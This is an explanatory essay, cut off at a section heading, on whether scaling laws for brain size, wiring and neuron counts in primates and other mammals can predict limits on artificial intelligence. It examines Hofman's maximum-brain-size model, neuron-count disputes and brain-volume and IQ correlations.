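# Can limits on human thinking predict the limits of artificial intelligence?

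## What does it mean to extend a scaling law from brains to machines?

*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), a review of how brains change with size, argues that evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence" with the human brain. In *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a niche they filled because they got there first.

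Both remarks are about living things, but people often apply them to computers. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), the human brain was the only general-purpose thinker people could study, so they have relied on what biologists know about brains to guess how far machines might go. The *limit argument* is that because human brains show limits or diminishing returns, artificial systems will also level off near the human level. The *growth argument* is that because ability rose so much during human evolution, it can rise far above the human level in machines.

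The writer Howey makes a mild version of the limit argument in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, where he expects computers to hit "a limit similar to ours", though at some multiple beyond us. By contrast, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts the variation in ability among humans and across species as one sign that much better thinkers are possible. Both arguments extend a pattern in brains beyond where it was observed, and whether that works depends largely on the kind of pattern.

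### Power laws

A *scaling law* is a regular relation between the size or resources of a system and some property of it. Many scaling laws are *power laws*, which have the form y = a·x^b, where x is the size or resources, y is the property, and a is a constant. The *exponent* b determines how y changes as x grows. If b is 1, doubling x doubles y. If b is above 1, y more than doubles; if b is between 0 and 1, y grows but less than doubles; if b is negative, y shrinks.

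For example, a cube with sides of length L has volume L³ and surface area 6L², so its surface area equals 6 times its volume to the power 2/3.

| Side | Volume | Surface | log₁₀ of volume | log₁₀ of surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 64 | 96 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 600 | 3.00 | 2.78 |

Whenever the volume grows eightfold, the surface grows fourfold. On ordinary axes, plotting surface against volume gives a curve that gets less steep as volume grows. The logarithms in the last two columns give a straight line that rises two units for every three units across, because taking logarithms of y = a·x^b gives log y = log a + b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope b. So when data form a straight line on logarithmic axes, the slope is the exponent.

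Geometry fixes the exponent for a cube, but for animals and computer programs, researchers have to measure a range of sizes and fit a line through the points. The fit is evidence about that range, and even there it calls for some caution, because many curves that aren't power laws look straight over a short stretch.

Individual cases can also differ greatly from what a scaling law predicts. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, brain mass in mammals grows as roughly the ¾ power of body mass, so a muskrat 16 times as heavy as a mouse has a brain about 8 times as heavy. Human brains are 7.5 times larger than this law predicts.

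### What the laws measure in brains and in networks

A *neuron* is a nerve cell that signals with electrical pulses. Its *axon* is a long fibre that carries those pulses to other cells at contact points called synapses. *Grey matter* is the tissue that holds the cell bodies and their short local fibres. *White matter* consists of long-distance axons, many wrapped in fatty insulation that speeds up the signal. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is grey matter and lies on top of white matter.

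Hofman fitted power laws to grey and white matter across the anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans). Grey matter scales with brain volume to the power of 0.985, and white matter to the power of 1.241. A brain with twice the volume therefore has 1.98 times the grey matter and 2.36 times the white matter, so white matter, the brain's cabling, takes up a greater share of larger brains.

An *artificial neural network* is a program built from many simple units with weighted connections between them. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers, mostly the weights of those connections. Training runs the program on examples, called the *training data*, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the *loss*, a measure of prediction error. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text. The loss on that piece is 1 bit if the model gave the correct piece a probability of one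 half, and 2 bits if it gave one quarter. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run the model.

A *neural scaling law* is a fitted relation between a network's error and its size, data or compute. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) cites the best-known case, the 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that the loss of language models falls along smooth power laws as parameters, data and compute increase. The exponent is negative because loss falls. With an invented exponent of −0.1, ten times the parameters would multiply the loss by about 0.79, a cut of about a fifth, and cutting it by another fifth would require another tenfold increase in parameters.

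The brain laws above describe volumes of tissue and the network laws describe prediction error, but neither describes intelligence. A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet according to Scientific American the cow is no smarter. Similarly, the loss curve doesn't show how much a given drop in loss improves a model's ability to plan or to prove a theorem. Anyone who uses either kind of law to argue that thinking has a ceiling, or that it has none, has to show how the measured quantity relates to ability.

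### Larger brains, and things that are not brains

*Extrapolation* means applying a relation to sizes outside the range in which it was measured, or to a different kind of system. These are two different steps, and writers on this subject often take both at once.

A scaling law can be extended from measured brains to larger brains of the same kind. The human brain, at about 1,400 cm³, is the largest in Hofman's primate data. He extends the curve to a hypothetical primate with a brain of 3,000 cm³ and finds that white matter would fill about half of it, compared with a third in humans. The prediction assumes *constant design*, meaning that the larger brain follows the same plan as the smaller ones. Hofman states this assumption alongside the upper limit he derives, and he grants that new structures could evolve.

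He also gives an example of how a change in design can make a scaling prediction wrong. If a mouse brain grew to human size and kept its shape, its surface area would grow as the 2/3 power of its volume, and the cortex would have a surface of about 480 cm². The human cortex actually has a surface of about 2,000 cm², roughly four times as large, because large brains fold.

The other kind of extension applies a scaling law from brains to a different kind of system. Such a law can fail even between two groups of mammals. In 2007, Jon Kaas and his colleagues compared primates with rodents, as Scientific American describes. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to the next, the number of neurons roughly doubles. In rodents it rises by only 60 percent, because their neurons get bigger as the brain does. Humans have about 100 billion neurons, by the article's figure, in a brain of 1.4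 kilograms. A rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms. A biologist who had measured only rodents could have found a scaling law that fit the data very well and wrongly concluded that no animal of human size could have so many neurons.

Some researchers extrapolate in the opposite direction, from machines to brains. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) takes two rules from artificial networks, that performance rises with the number of parameters and that training compute rises with the square of that number, and applies them to a hypothetical human with a brain twice the normal size. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, the doubled one would need four times as long, or 60 years, which might be why such a brain never evolved. But this assumes that both brains do the same amount of computation per second. A brain with twice as many synapses would presumably do about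 twice as much, in which case the same rule gives 30 years.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to brains in the first place. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) raises the same question about Chinchilla, a related result on how to split a compute budget between model size and data. The experiments behind it tested transformers, the network design in most current language models, but no other designs or biological systems.

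### Three meanings of "limit"

Sometimes a "limit" is only a fitted curve that flattens. Howey points to chess programs, whose ratings passed those of the best humans and then, by his account, began to rise more slowly somewhere above 3,500 points. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes a true plateau. If every generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, the system can improve forever but never exceed double its starting level. But a curve can also keep slowing without reaching a plateau. As a cube gets bigger, its surface area falls further behind its volume but still grows without limit. "Diminishing returns" describes both cases, and the two can look much alike over the range anyone has measured. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific American, doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light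 and thinks a law of diminishing returns is more likely.

Other limits are engineering trade-offs within one design. Doubling the width of an axon doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its pulses by only about 40 percent, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian in the same article. This constrains any animal that thinks with axons, but an optical fibre has different trade-offs. Machines can also run into the limits of a particular design. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a hardware paradigm, because even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. A stall in silicon progress would therefore not, by itself, show that intelligence had reached a limit.

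Other bounds come from physics or mathematics and apply to everything. No signal travels faster than light, and no computer of the ordinary kind, however fast, can solve an undecidable problem (one for which no general procedure exists). *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) adds that any agent made of matter has finite memory, finite compute and finite bandwidth to the outside world, and calls these "physical hard limits". This is surely true, but it only rules out an infinite mind. The limit could still be just above the cleverest human or a billion times higher. Walsh likewise sees no reason to think humans are at or close to such a limit, and little reason to think it lies far beyond them.

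These meanings are easy to confuse. Walsh puts the speed of light next to Dunbar's number, a cap of 100 to 250 on the stable relationships a person can maintain, which comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. The speed of light limits everything, but Dunbar's number is a pattern fitted to one order of mammals, and there is no obvious reason it would apply to a program that can store records of its contacts. The limit argument is weakest when it moves from a trade-off in axons to a ceiling on thought.

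### Which machines the question is about

The question covers *arbitrary cognitive computing systems*, meaning any physical systems that learn, predict and plan. Today's language models are one example. Others would include a faithful simulation of a human brain, ten thousand programs working as a team, a machine on hardware nobody has invented yet, and an enlarged biological brain.

This breadth matters because much of what shapes human thought is particular to humans. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) attributes the character of human minds to limited time, computation and communication, and notes that not all intelligent systems share these constraints. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists more constraints on the brain, including cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and argues that possible systems escape some or all of them. The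 need for breadth also weighs against easy optimism about AI. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that scaling laws do not prove that one architecture can become every other by growing. A loss curve for transformers covers only the kind of system it was measured on, as does a white-matter curve for primates.

The limit argument also has to prove more than the growth argument. To show that every such system must level off near the human level, it needs a *shared constraint*, one that holds for brains and machines whatever they are made of. The forum post *Limits to Learning* at least proposes a candidate, the supply of data. The growth argument needs only one kind of buildable system that goes well past the human level.

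A careful forecast of superhuman AI doesn't have to assume that intelligence can grow forever. Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among the unsupported assumptions behind such predictions, which may be a fair description of some enthusiasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) doesn't make that assumption. It considers a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, but still expects physics and the theory of computation to limit whatever comes after. A forecast does need some idea of how ability responds to added resources and better design, which MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) calls the general question of "capability gain". An answer for all cognitive systems would be a scaling law with ability itself on the vertical axis, and neither primate anatomy nor the loss of a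 language model provides one.

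## Why might the human brain be near a limit?

Hofman makes the most detailed argument that brains have a limit, starting with their wiring. If each of a brain's U processing units connected directly to all the others, the brain would need U(U−1) connections, so a brain with three times as many units would need about nine times as many connections. Real brains have fewer. Hofman estimates that a human cerebrum has three times as many cortical processing units as a rhesus monkey's, but only six times as many insulated long-distance axons. Each unit therefore connects directly to a smaller share of the others, yet the wiring still takes up more of the brain.

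Hofman's exponents, 0.985 for grey matter and 1.241 for white matter, mean that as brains get larger, the grey share hardly changes while the white share keeps rising. All the other parts of the brain have to fit into the remaining space, and Hofman calculated his limit from the size of that space.

### From wiring to a maximum size

The parts outside the cortex and its white matter are *subcortical*. They include the brain stem and the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. If V is the volume of the whole brain, G the grey matter of the cortex and W the white matter, the subcortical volume is

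S = V − G − W.

When a brain grows by 1 cm³, the exponents imply that the cortex and its wiring grow by 0.985g + 1.241w cm³, where g and w are the shares of grey and white matter at that size. In a brain that is 45% grey and 36% white matter, this comes to 0.89 cm³, which leaves 0.11 cm³ for everything else. As brains get larger, w rises and the sum gets closer to 1. Once the sum passes 1, the cortex and its wiring grow by more than the brain as a whole, so the subcortical parts have to shrink.

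Hofman calculates that subcortical volume peaks at 366 cm³ in a brain of 3,575 cm³, about two and a half times the size of a human brain. Modern humans have about two-thirds of that subcortical volume. In still larger brains it shrinks, reaching zero at a brain size of about 8,750 cm³, when the brain would consist only of cortex and wiring. He takes the peak as the point of greatest processing capacity and argues that larger brains would be increasingly inefficient.

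### How firm is the 3,500 figure?

The model overestimates the white matter in human brains, which are the largest in the data. Hofman reports that white matter fills 22% of a monkey brain of 100 cm³. In the model, this share grows as brain volume to the power 0.241 (1.241 minus 1), so at 1,400 cm³ it should be 22% × 14^0.241, or about 42%. The same calculation gives about 50% at 3,000 cm³, close to the 49% that Hofman predicts. But he gives the actual human share as about 35%, which is about 490 cm³ of white matter in a brain of 1,400 cm³, compared with the roughly 580 cm³ the model predicts.

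An error of 90 cm³ is small compared with the whole brain. But the model calculates subcortical volume by subtracting two large volumes from a third, so small percentage errors in those volumes become large percentage errors in the result. If the line overshot by the same proportion at 3,500 cm³, it would be wrong by almost 290 cm³, which is most of the 366 cm³ the model predicts for all the subcortical parts.

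Hofman seems to have calculated the peak from a lower curve for white matter, because his figures for the peak are only consistent with a human brain that is about 45% grey and 36% white matter. Elsewhere in the review he gives the human grey matter share as 50%. The table keeps his exponents and shows where the peak would fall with different starting shares.

| Grey matter in a human brain | White matter in a human brain | Brain size at which subcortical volume peaks |
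|---|---|---|
| 45% | 36% | 3,575 cm³ (Hofman's result) |
| 45% | 35% | about 4,100 cm³ |
| 50% | 35% | about 2,800 cm³ |
| 45% | 42% | about 1,900 cm³ |
| 50% | 42% | about 1,200 cm³ |

In the last row, humans are already past the peak. The peak's position depends just as much on the exponents. Hofman's pair of exponents implies that white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.26. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* measured a new set of anthropoid brains and found a power of about 3.5/3, or 1.17. With that exponent and Hofman's original shares, the peak moves past 11,000 cm³, some eight times the size of a human brain.

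The evidence for the trend is much stronger than the evidence for the peak. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* covers primate brains across a 350-fold range of sizes and finds that white matter rises from about a third of the cerebrum in smaller species to 48% in humans. (This share is higher than Hofman's 35% of the whole brain because the cerebrum excludes the cerebellum and brain stem.) Larger brains also had fewer connections relative to their size, especially over long distances, and signals took longer routes. Wiring therefore becomes a heavier burden as primate brains get larger, but the data don't show at what size it becomes too heavy.

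### What the peak leaves out

Even if the peak were exactly right, it would be a peak in the volume of some brain parts. Hofman's model contains no measurement of cognition, and it doesn't use the results of studies that compare people's brain volume with their test scores. Hofman focuses on subcortical volume because he thinks a brain whose cortex crowds out everything else may be worse at integrating information. That's plausible, but it doesn't follow that processing power peaks at the same brain size as subcortical volume, or that it peaks at all.

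Elephants show that subcortical volume can be a poor measure of processing power. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) describes the dissection of an African elephant brain that weighed about 4.6 kilograms. Its cerebellum and other non-cortical parts together weighed about 1.7 kilograms, more than four times the maximum that Hofman's model allows for any primate. If subcortical volume measured processing power, elephants would easily outperform every possible primate.

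Hofman's limit assumes a constant design, so it covers only brains built on the primate plan, which an elephant's is not. He sees no gradual path to improvement "within the limits of the existing 'Bauplan'" (the basic body plan). This restriction makes his claim easier to defend but much narrower. Some animals with other plans already have brains well above 3,500 cm³. The largest dolphin brain in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) weighed more than 6 kilograms.

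### Folds and delays

Hofman also cites two estimates that arrive at similar sizes using other methods. One, by Prothero and Sundsten in 1984, is based on the folding of the cortex. Folding fits more cortical surface into the skull, but the fibres from each fold have to pass through an opening at its base to reach the white matter below. Larger brains have more folds, and the folds are narrower. Prothero and Sundsten calculated that the total area of these openings is greatest at a brain size of 2,800 cm³. A larger brain would have more cortex but less room to connect it to the rest of the brain.

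Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick look at delays instead, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995). They treat the brain as a control system that compares each incoming signal with everything in memory, and ask how quickly it can do this. Each synapse delays a signal by about 2 milliseconds, and travel along axons adds further delay. With more connections per element, the signal crosses fewer synapses, but the extra wiring makes the brain bigger, so the signal has farther to travel.

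If a brain has M memory elements and each connects to I others, a signal needs about log M / log I steps to reach any of them. Cochrane and colleagues worked out three cases for a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses:

| Connections per element | Steps | Diameter of the brain | Delay at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

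The middle row is roughly a human brain. The two delays are equal there, which the authors take as a sign that the brain is well optimised. When they vary the connections and axon speed together, the human brain performs 20–30% below the best possible result, which comes at about twice its present volume. Their conclusion is more pessimistic, putting humans within 10–20% of the maximum. They don't explain the difference, but they say the curve is a broad plateau, so its exact top may not mean much.

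Cochrane and colleagues also calculate that growing fourfold to make room for thicker, faster axons would raise a brain's intelligence by about 25%, or about 15% once the extra blood vessels it would need are included. That is a very small gain for so much growth, but it depends on their definition of intelligence, which is essentially the amount of memory a system can consult per second, along with the rate at which it takes in information. They explicitly leave out whether the system uses clever methods to choose a response. This definition is sensible for an animal dodging a predator, but it seems much less suitable for someone who spends a year on a proof, where the method matters far more than a delay of a few milliseconds.

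Heat and blood supply are weaker constraints. Hofman cites Cochrane and colleagues as saying that neither is likely to limit the brain until it reaches ten times its present size. But Cochrane and colleagues wrote ten times the present diameter, which would be a thousand times the volume. They find that blood vessels would become a problem sooner, because vessels take up about a fourteenth of a human brain and that share doubles each time the radius doubles. After three doublings, vessels would fill more than half the skull, but there would still be room for about 250 times as much working tissue as humans have now.

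The three estimates of the best size for a brain are roughly 2,800, 2,800 and 3,500 cm³. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hofman's figure could easily have been different, and in the Cochrane estimate, brains somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum perform almost as well. All three also assume brains that use ordinary neurons and axons. Cochrane and colleagues didn't think their result applied to machines, and they describe computers as a competitor that keeps improving while human brains do not.

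### Why not build a brain from better parts?

If long wires are a problem in larger brains, smaller or faster parts could solve it. Douglas Fox's 2011 article in Scientific American explains why neurons are difficult to shrink or speed up.

In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, which allows each one to connect to more of the others. But larger neurons sit further apart, so their axons must be longer, and longer axons must also be thicker to avoid slowing the brain down. According to the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski, if a growing brain fully maintained its connectivity and speed, the bundle of axons joining its two halves would swell so quickly that it pushed them apart, cancelling out any gain. As a compromise, brains group neurons with similar jobs into tightly connected modules, with few long-distance links between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that the many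 specialised areas of large brains, which researchers long saw as a mark of intelligence, may mostly be a way of coping with this problem.

However, brains can't cut back on long-distance links without drawbacks. Fox describes a 2009 study in which people whose brain areas communicated by shorter routes tended to have higher IQs. These links also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and communication accounts for 80% of the energy used in the cortex.

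Shrinking the parts runs into a different problem. Neurons make their electrical pulses with *ion channels*, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. The valves are so small that heat alone can flip them open. A neuron copes by using many at once, so that one faulty valve makes little difference, but a thinner axon has room for fewer. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six times a second by accident, and if they were slightly thinner they would do so more than 100 times a second. Stiffer valves would be more reliable, but a neuron would need more energy to open them. (Computer chips have noise and wiring problems too, though engineers can change the parts.)

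Vijay Balasubramanian concludes that adding more brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. He may well be right, but we can't infer from this how close the human brain is to a limit. Primates have densely packed neurons, so a limit worked out from the trade-offs in other mammals would probably have been too low for them.

### Did elephants and whales hit the same ceiling?

Another argument, found in online discussions, is based on the fact that humans, elephants and whales evolved large brains separately. If all three lineages stopped at a similar number of neurons, somewhere between 100 and 200 billion, they may have reached the same limit.

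The counts are wrong, which undermines what would otherwise be decent evidence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in their elephant, three times the human average of 86 billion. They counted half of one animal's brain and doubled the result, so the exact figure could be off. Of the elephant's neurons, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, possibly because controlling a trunk takes so much processing. Its cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but held only a third as many neurons.

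Cortical cell counts for whales and dolphins depend heavily on the method. In *stereology*, researchers count cells in sampled slices of tissue and scale up to the whole cortex. With the *isotropic fractionator*, they dissolve the tissue into an even suspension and count the cell nuclei in it.

| Animal | Neurons in the cortex | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion | Fractionator |
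| Gorilla, orangutan | about 9 billion | Estimate |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | Fractionator |
| Minke whale | 13 billion | Stereology |
| Harbour porpoise | 15 billion | Stereology |
| Pilot whale | over 37 billion | Stereology |
| Pilot whale | about 3 billion | Prediction from hoofed mammals |

The two figures for the pilot whale differ by a factor of twelve. The high figure comes from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014), which used stereology and reported that the long-finned pilot whale had more neurons in its neocortex than any mammal studied until then. Ridgway and colleagues later reported the same of the killer whale. The low figure comes from researchers who use the fractionator. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, they measured pigs, antelopes and giraffes, then extended the result to whales,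 which belong to the same larger group. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, they find the high counts hard to accept partly because such counts would undermine the idea that the number of cortical neurons predicts cognitive ability.

Neither side has conclusive evidence. The low figure comes from applying one kind of animal's scaling law to another, which fails between rodents and primates. On the other side, Ridgway and colleagues made their counts in the mid-1980s and sampled only a few areas of the cortex. Estimates vary even for humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages for the human cortex were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

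The argument that these lineages reached a shared ceiling fails whichever counting method is right. If the low whale count is correct, humans have about five times as many cortical neurons as a pilot whale and three times as many as an elephant, so the lineages didn't stop at the same number. If the high count is correct, a pilot whale has more than twice as many as a human, so mammals can far exceed the human number, and having many cortical neurons isn't enough to produce human abilities.

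Fox reports a better version of the argument from the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but Roth says their circuits for vision, navigation and memory all have the same basic arrangement. If evolution has produced the same arrangement repeatedly, there may be little room left to improve it. This could be true of the circuits, but we can't infer from it how large a brain can get before adding more circuits stops helping. All these animals also use neurons, so we can't learn from comparing them whether something else would work better.

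### Evolution stops early

Natural selection favours a larger brain only while the extra thinking adds more to an animal's chances of leaving descendants than the extra tissue takes away. If extra tissue reduces those chances at all, brains will stop growing at a size where a larger brain would still think better. So the fact that human brains stopped growing doesn't show that growth had stopped being useful for thinking.

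The biggest drawback of a larger brain is probably the extra food it needs. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Scientific American's updated version of Fox's article, describes Suzana Herculano-Houzel's view of the problem. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and they already spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. They can get enough energy for a bigger body or a bigger brain, but not both. Humans have 86 billion neurons and spend 20% of their calories on them. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made this possible, because it lets people get far more energy from the same food. Our ancestors began to cook around 1.5 million years ago, at roughly the time when their brains went from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion. The timing doesn't prove that cooking was the cause, but if she's right, a change in diet raised the limit on brain size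 without any change to the neurons themselves.

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but Hofman doubts that this sets the limit on brain size, because much of the brain's growth can happen after birth. That later growth requires a long childhood. Primates with larger brains tend to have one baby at a time, mature later and reproduce more slowly, so larger brains can put a species at a disadvantage even if they make every individual cleverer.

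The fossil record fits this picture fairly well. *Evolution may have capped human brain size* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which Jeffrey Stibel analysed about 800 skull capacities from humans and their extinct relatives. Brain growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago, and size peaked roughly 100,000 years ago. Since then, brains have been larger in cold periods and smaller in warm ones. Stibel suggests that large brains used too much energy and produced too much heat in warm climates, and that people compensated by shifting mental work onto tools, language and shared culture. A limit on what neurons can compute wouldn't obviously vary with climate. Cochrane and colleagues note that Neanderthals' brain cavities were up to 20% larger than ours, yet Neanderthals died out, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution simply pushes brains to their best size.

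Hofman's own numbers also support this. If processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of 3,500 cm³, then human brains stopped growing at about 40% of that size, so something other than the limit in his model stopped them.

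## How do brain size, time and practice affect human ability?

A scaling law for cognition itself would need measurements of how well people or animals think, which Hofman's model doesn't use. Researchers have looked for such a law by comparing species, comparing people, and timing people as they practise a task.

### Counting neurons instead of weighing brains

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's lab has used the isotropic fractionator, a method for counting brain cells, on dozens of species and found that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.5 in rodents and about 1.0 in primates. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel explains that her count of 86 billion neurons for humans matches what the primate rule predicts for a brain of that size, so she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. A rodent brain of the same size would have about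 12 billion neurons.

This would explain some otherwise awkward comparisons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, points out that a capuchin monkey has a brain of 52 grams and a capybara, a giant rodent, has one of 75 grams, yet the capuchin has a much richer range of behaviour. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams. Nobody seems to have counted the neurons in that pair, but *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* gives 2.2 billion neurons for a pig's brain of 68 grams and 3.8 billion for a bonnet monkey's brain of 62 grams. The number of synapses explains less. The little evidence available suggests that mammals pack synapses about equally densely, which would give the cow as many as the chimpanzee. (How much cleverer monkeys are than hoofed animals is itself uncertain. Herculano-Houzel calls the difference "anecdotally evident".)

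The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from the brains of four men, and that with so small a sample the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, from five elderly women, averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual number. Even the lowest of these estimates is about five times what a rodent brain of human size would hold, so the contrast between primates and rodents still holds. But nine brains are too few to establish that humans fall exactly on the primate line.

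Herculano-Houzel's larger claim is that the number of neurons limits what a species can do. She therefore expected elephants to have fewer neurons than humans, as she told an interviewer in Muehlhauser (2014), *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*. When they turned out to have more, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, she concluded that cortical neurons are the ones that matter. That may well be right, but she revised her claim to fit this finding, so the finding can't also count as evidence for the revised claim.

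Whales are a better test because her group had already predicted low neuron counts for them. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 3.2 billion neurons in a cortex about twice as heavy as a human's. That count is a quarter of the earlier estimate from stereology. If it is right, this whale fits the revised idea, though the dispute over other whales continues.

### Brain size or brain size for a given body?

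For a long time, biologists compared brains with bodies, reasoning that running a body takes a certain amount of brain and the rest is available for thought. The *encephalization quotient*, or EQ, is the mass of an animal's brain divided by the mass expected for its body. In Harry Jerison's version, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 × P^0.667, where P is body mass in grams. This is about 195 grams for a 65-kilogram person, so a 1,400-gram brain gives an EQ of about 7.

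EQ predicts cognitive ability poorly among primates. Capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Deaner and colleagues found this pattern more generally in *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability across Non-Human Primates* (2007). They compared various measures of the brain with estimates of each primate group's general ability from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies). In a later comparison, 567 animals from 36 species attempted two problems that required self-control. Absolute brain volume again predicted performance best, and accounted for considerably more of the variation than brain volume adjusted for body mass.

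van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, give enough detail to see how large the effect is. They used results from 421 animals of 41 species. An experimenter hid a reward under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. The share of correct choices rose by 0.11 for each unit of the natural logarithm of brain mass, so doubling the brain added about 8 percentage points. EQ had no significant effect. With all 41 species, the effect of brain size just missed significance once the researchers corrected for running more than one test. In the 11 species with at least ten animals each, the slope was almost the same and the evidence for it was much stronger.

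This looks a lot like a scaling law for cognition, and one with diminishing returns, since each extra gram of brain adds less than the one before. But nobody can score more than 100% on the cup test. The line for the 11 species is

score = 0.137 + 0.114 × ln(brain mass in grams).

It predicts a score of 66% for a brain of 100 grams, 100% at about 1,900 grams and 107% at 3,500 grams. Scores can't exceed 100% on the test, so they have to level off before 3,500 grams, whatever larger brains might be capable of.

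It's also unclear what the test measures. Species with larger brains did better even with no delay, when there was almost nothing to remember, and as the delay grew, their scores fell just as fast as those of other species. Much of their advantage may therefore come from paying attention. Van Schaik and colleagues take the results as a sign of general ability, but *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* reports that it is still uncertain whether absolute brain size predicts performance on particular tasks or only on combined measures.

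Body size also has to be considered. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that if two species have equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity to spare, a difference that absolute brain size doesn't capture. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, calculate that body mass alone explains about 90% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons across primates. Apes have larger bodies and brains than most monkeys, and they take longer to grow up. A few dozen related species may not be enough to tell which of these differences makes apes better at finding food under a cup.

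### Brain volume and test scores among people

Brain size varies less among people than among species, but people can all take the same tests, and thousands have had brain scans. The table shows the main results. The correlation r between brain volume and test scores would be 1 if scores rose with volume in a perfect straight line, and 0 if the two had no linear relation. r² is the share of the variation in scores that brain volume statistically accounts for.

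| Study | People | Compared with brain volume | r | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2015 | over 8,000 | IQ | 0.24 | 6% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 | IQ | 0.24 | 6% |
| Nave and colleagues, 2019 | 13,608 | Reasoning test | 0.19 | 4% |
| Nave and colleagues, 2019 | 13,608 | Educational attainment | 0.12 | 1% |

The 2015 study, *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 earlier studies and found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished. Earlier estimates were therefore too high. The 2022 study, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, repeated the analysis in many different ways. Most reasonable choices gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Nave and colleagues avoided the problem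 of unpublished results by announcing their analysis in advance and running it on a single large British sample, for *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*

People with larger brains tend to have higher IQ scores, but the link is weak. The correlation is 0.24, and IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average. About 94% of the variation in scores has other sources, including errors in the tests.

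One possible reason is that brain volume is a poor guide to how many neurons a person has. Among the five women in Goriely's article, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a trend, but they rule out a very tight relationship between weight and neuron count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that counts of cortical neurons differ between individuals by 100% or more. Researchers can't count neurons in living people, so they can't directly compare those counts with test scores. Caspar and colleagues describe the evidence within species as equivocal: guppies bred for larger brains perform better, laboratory mice with more neurons don't, and in humans indirect measures of neuron number show a moderate effect that differs between the sexes.

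### People with very little brain tissue

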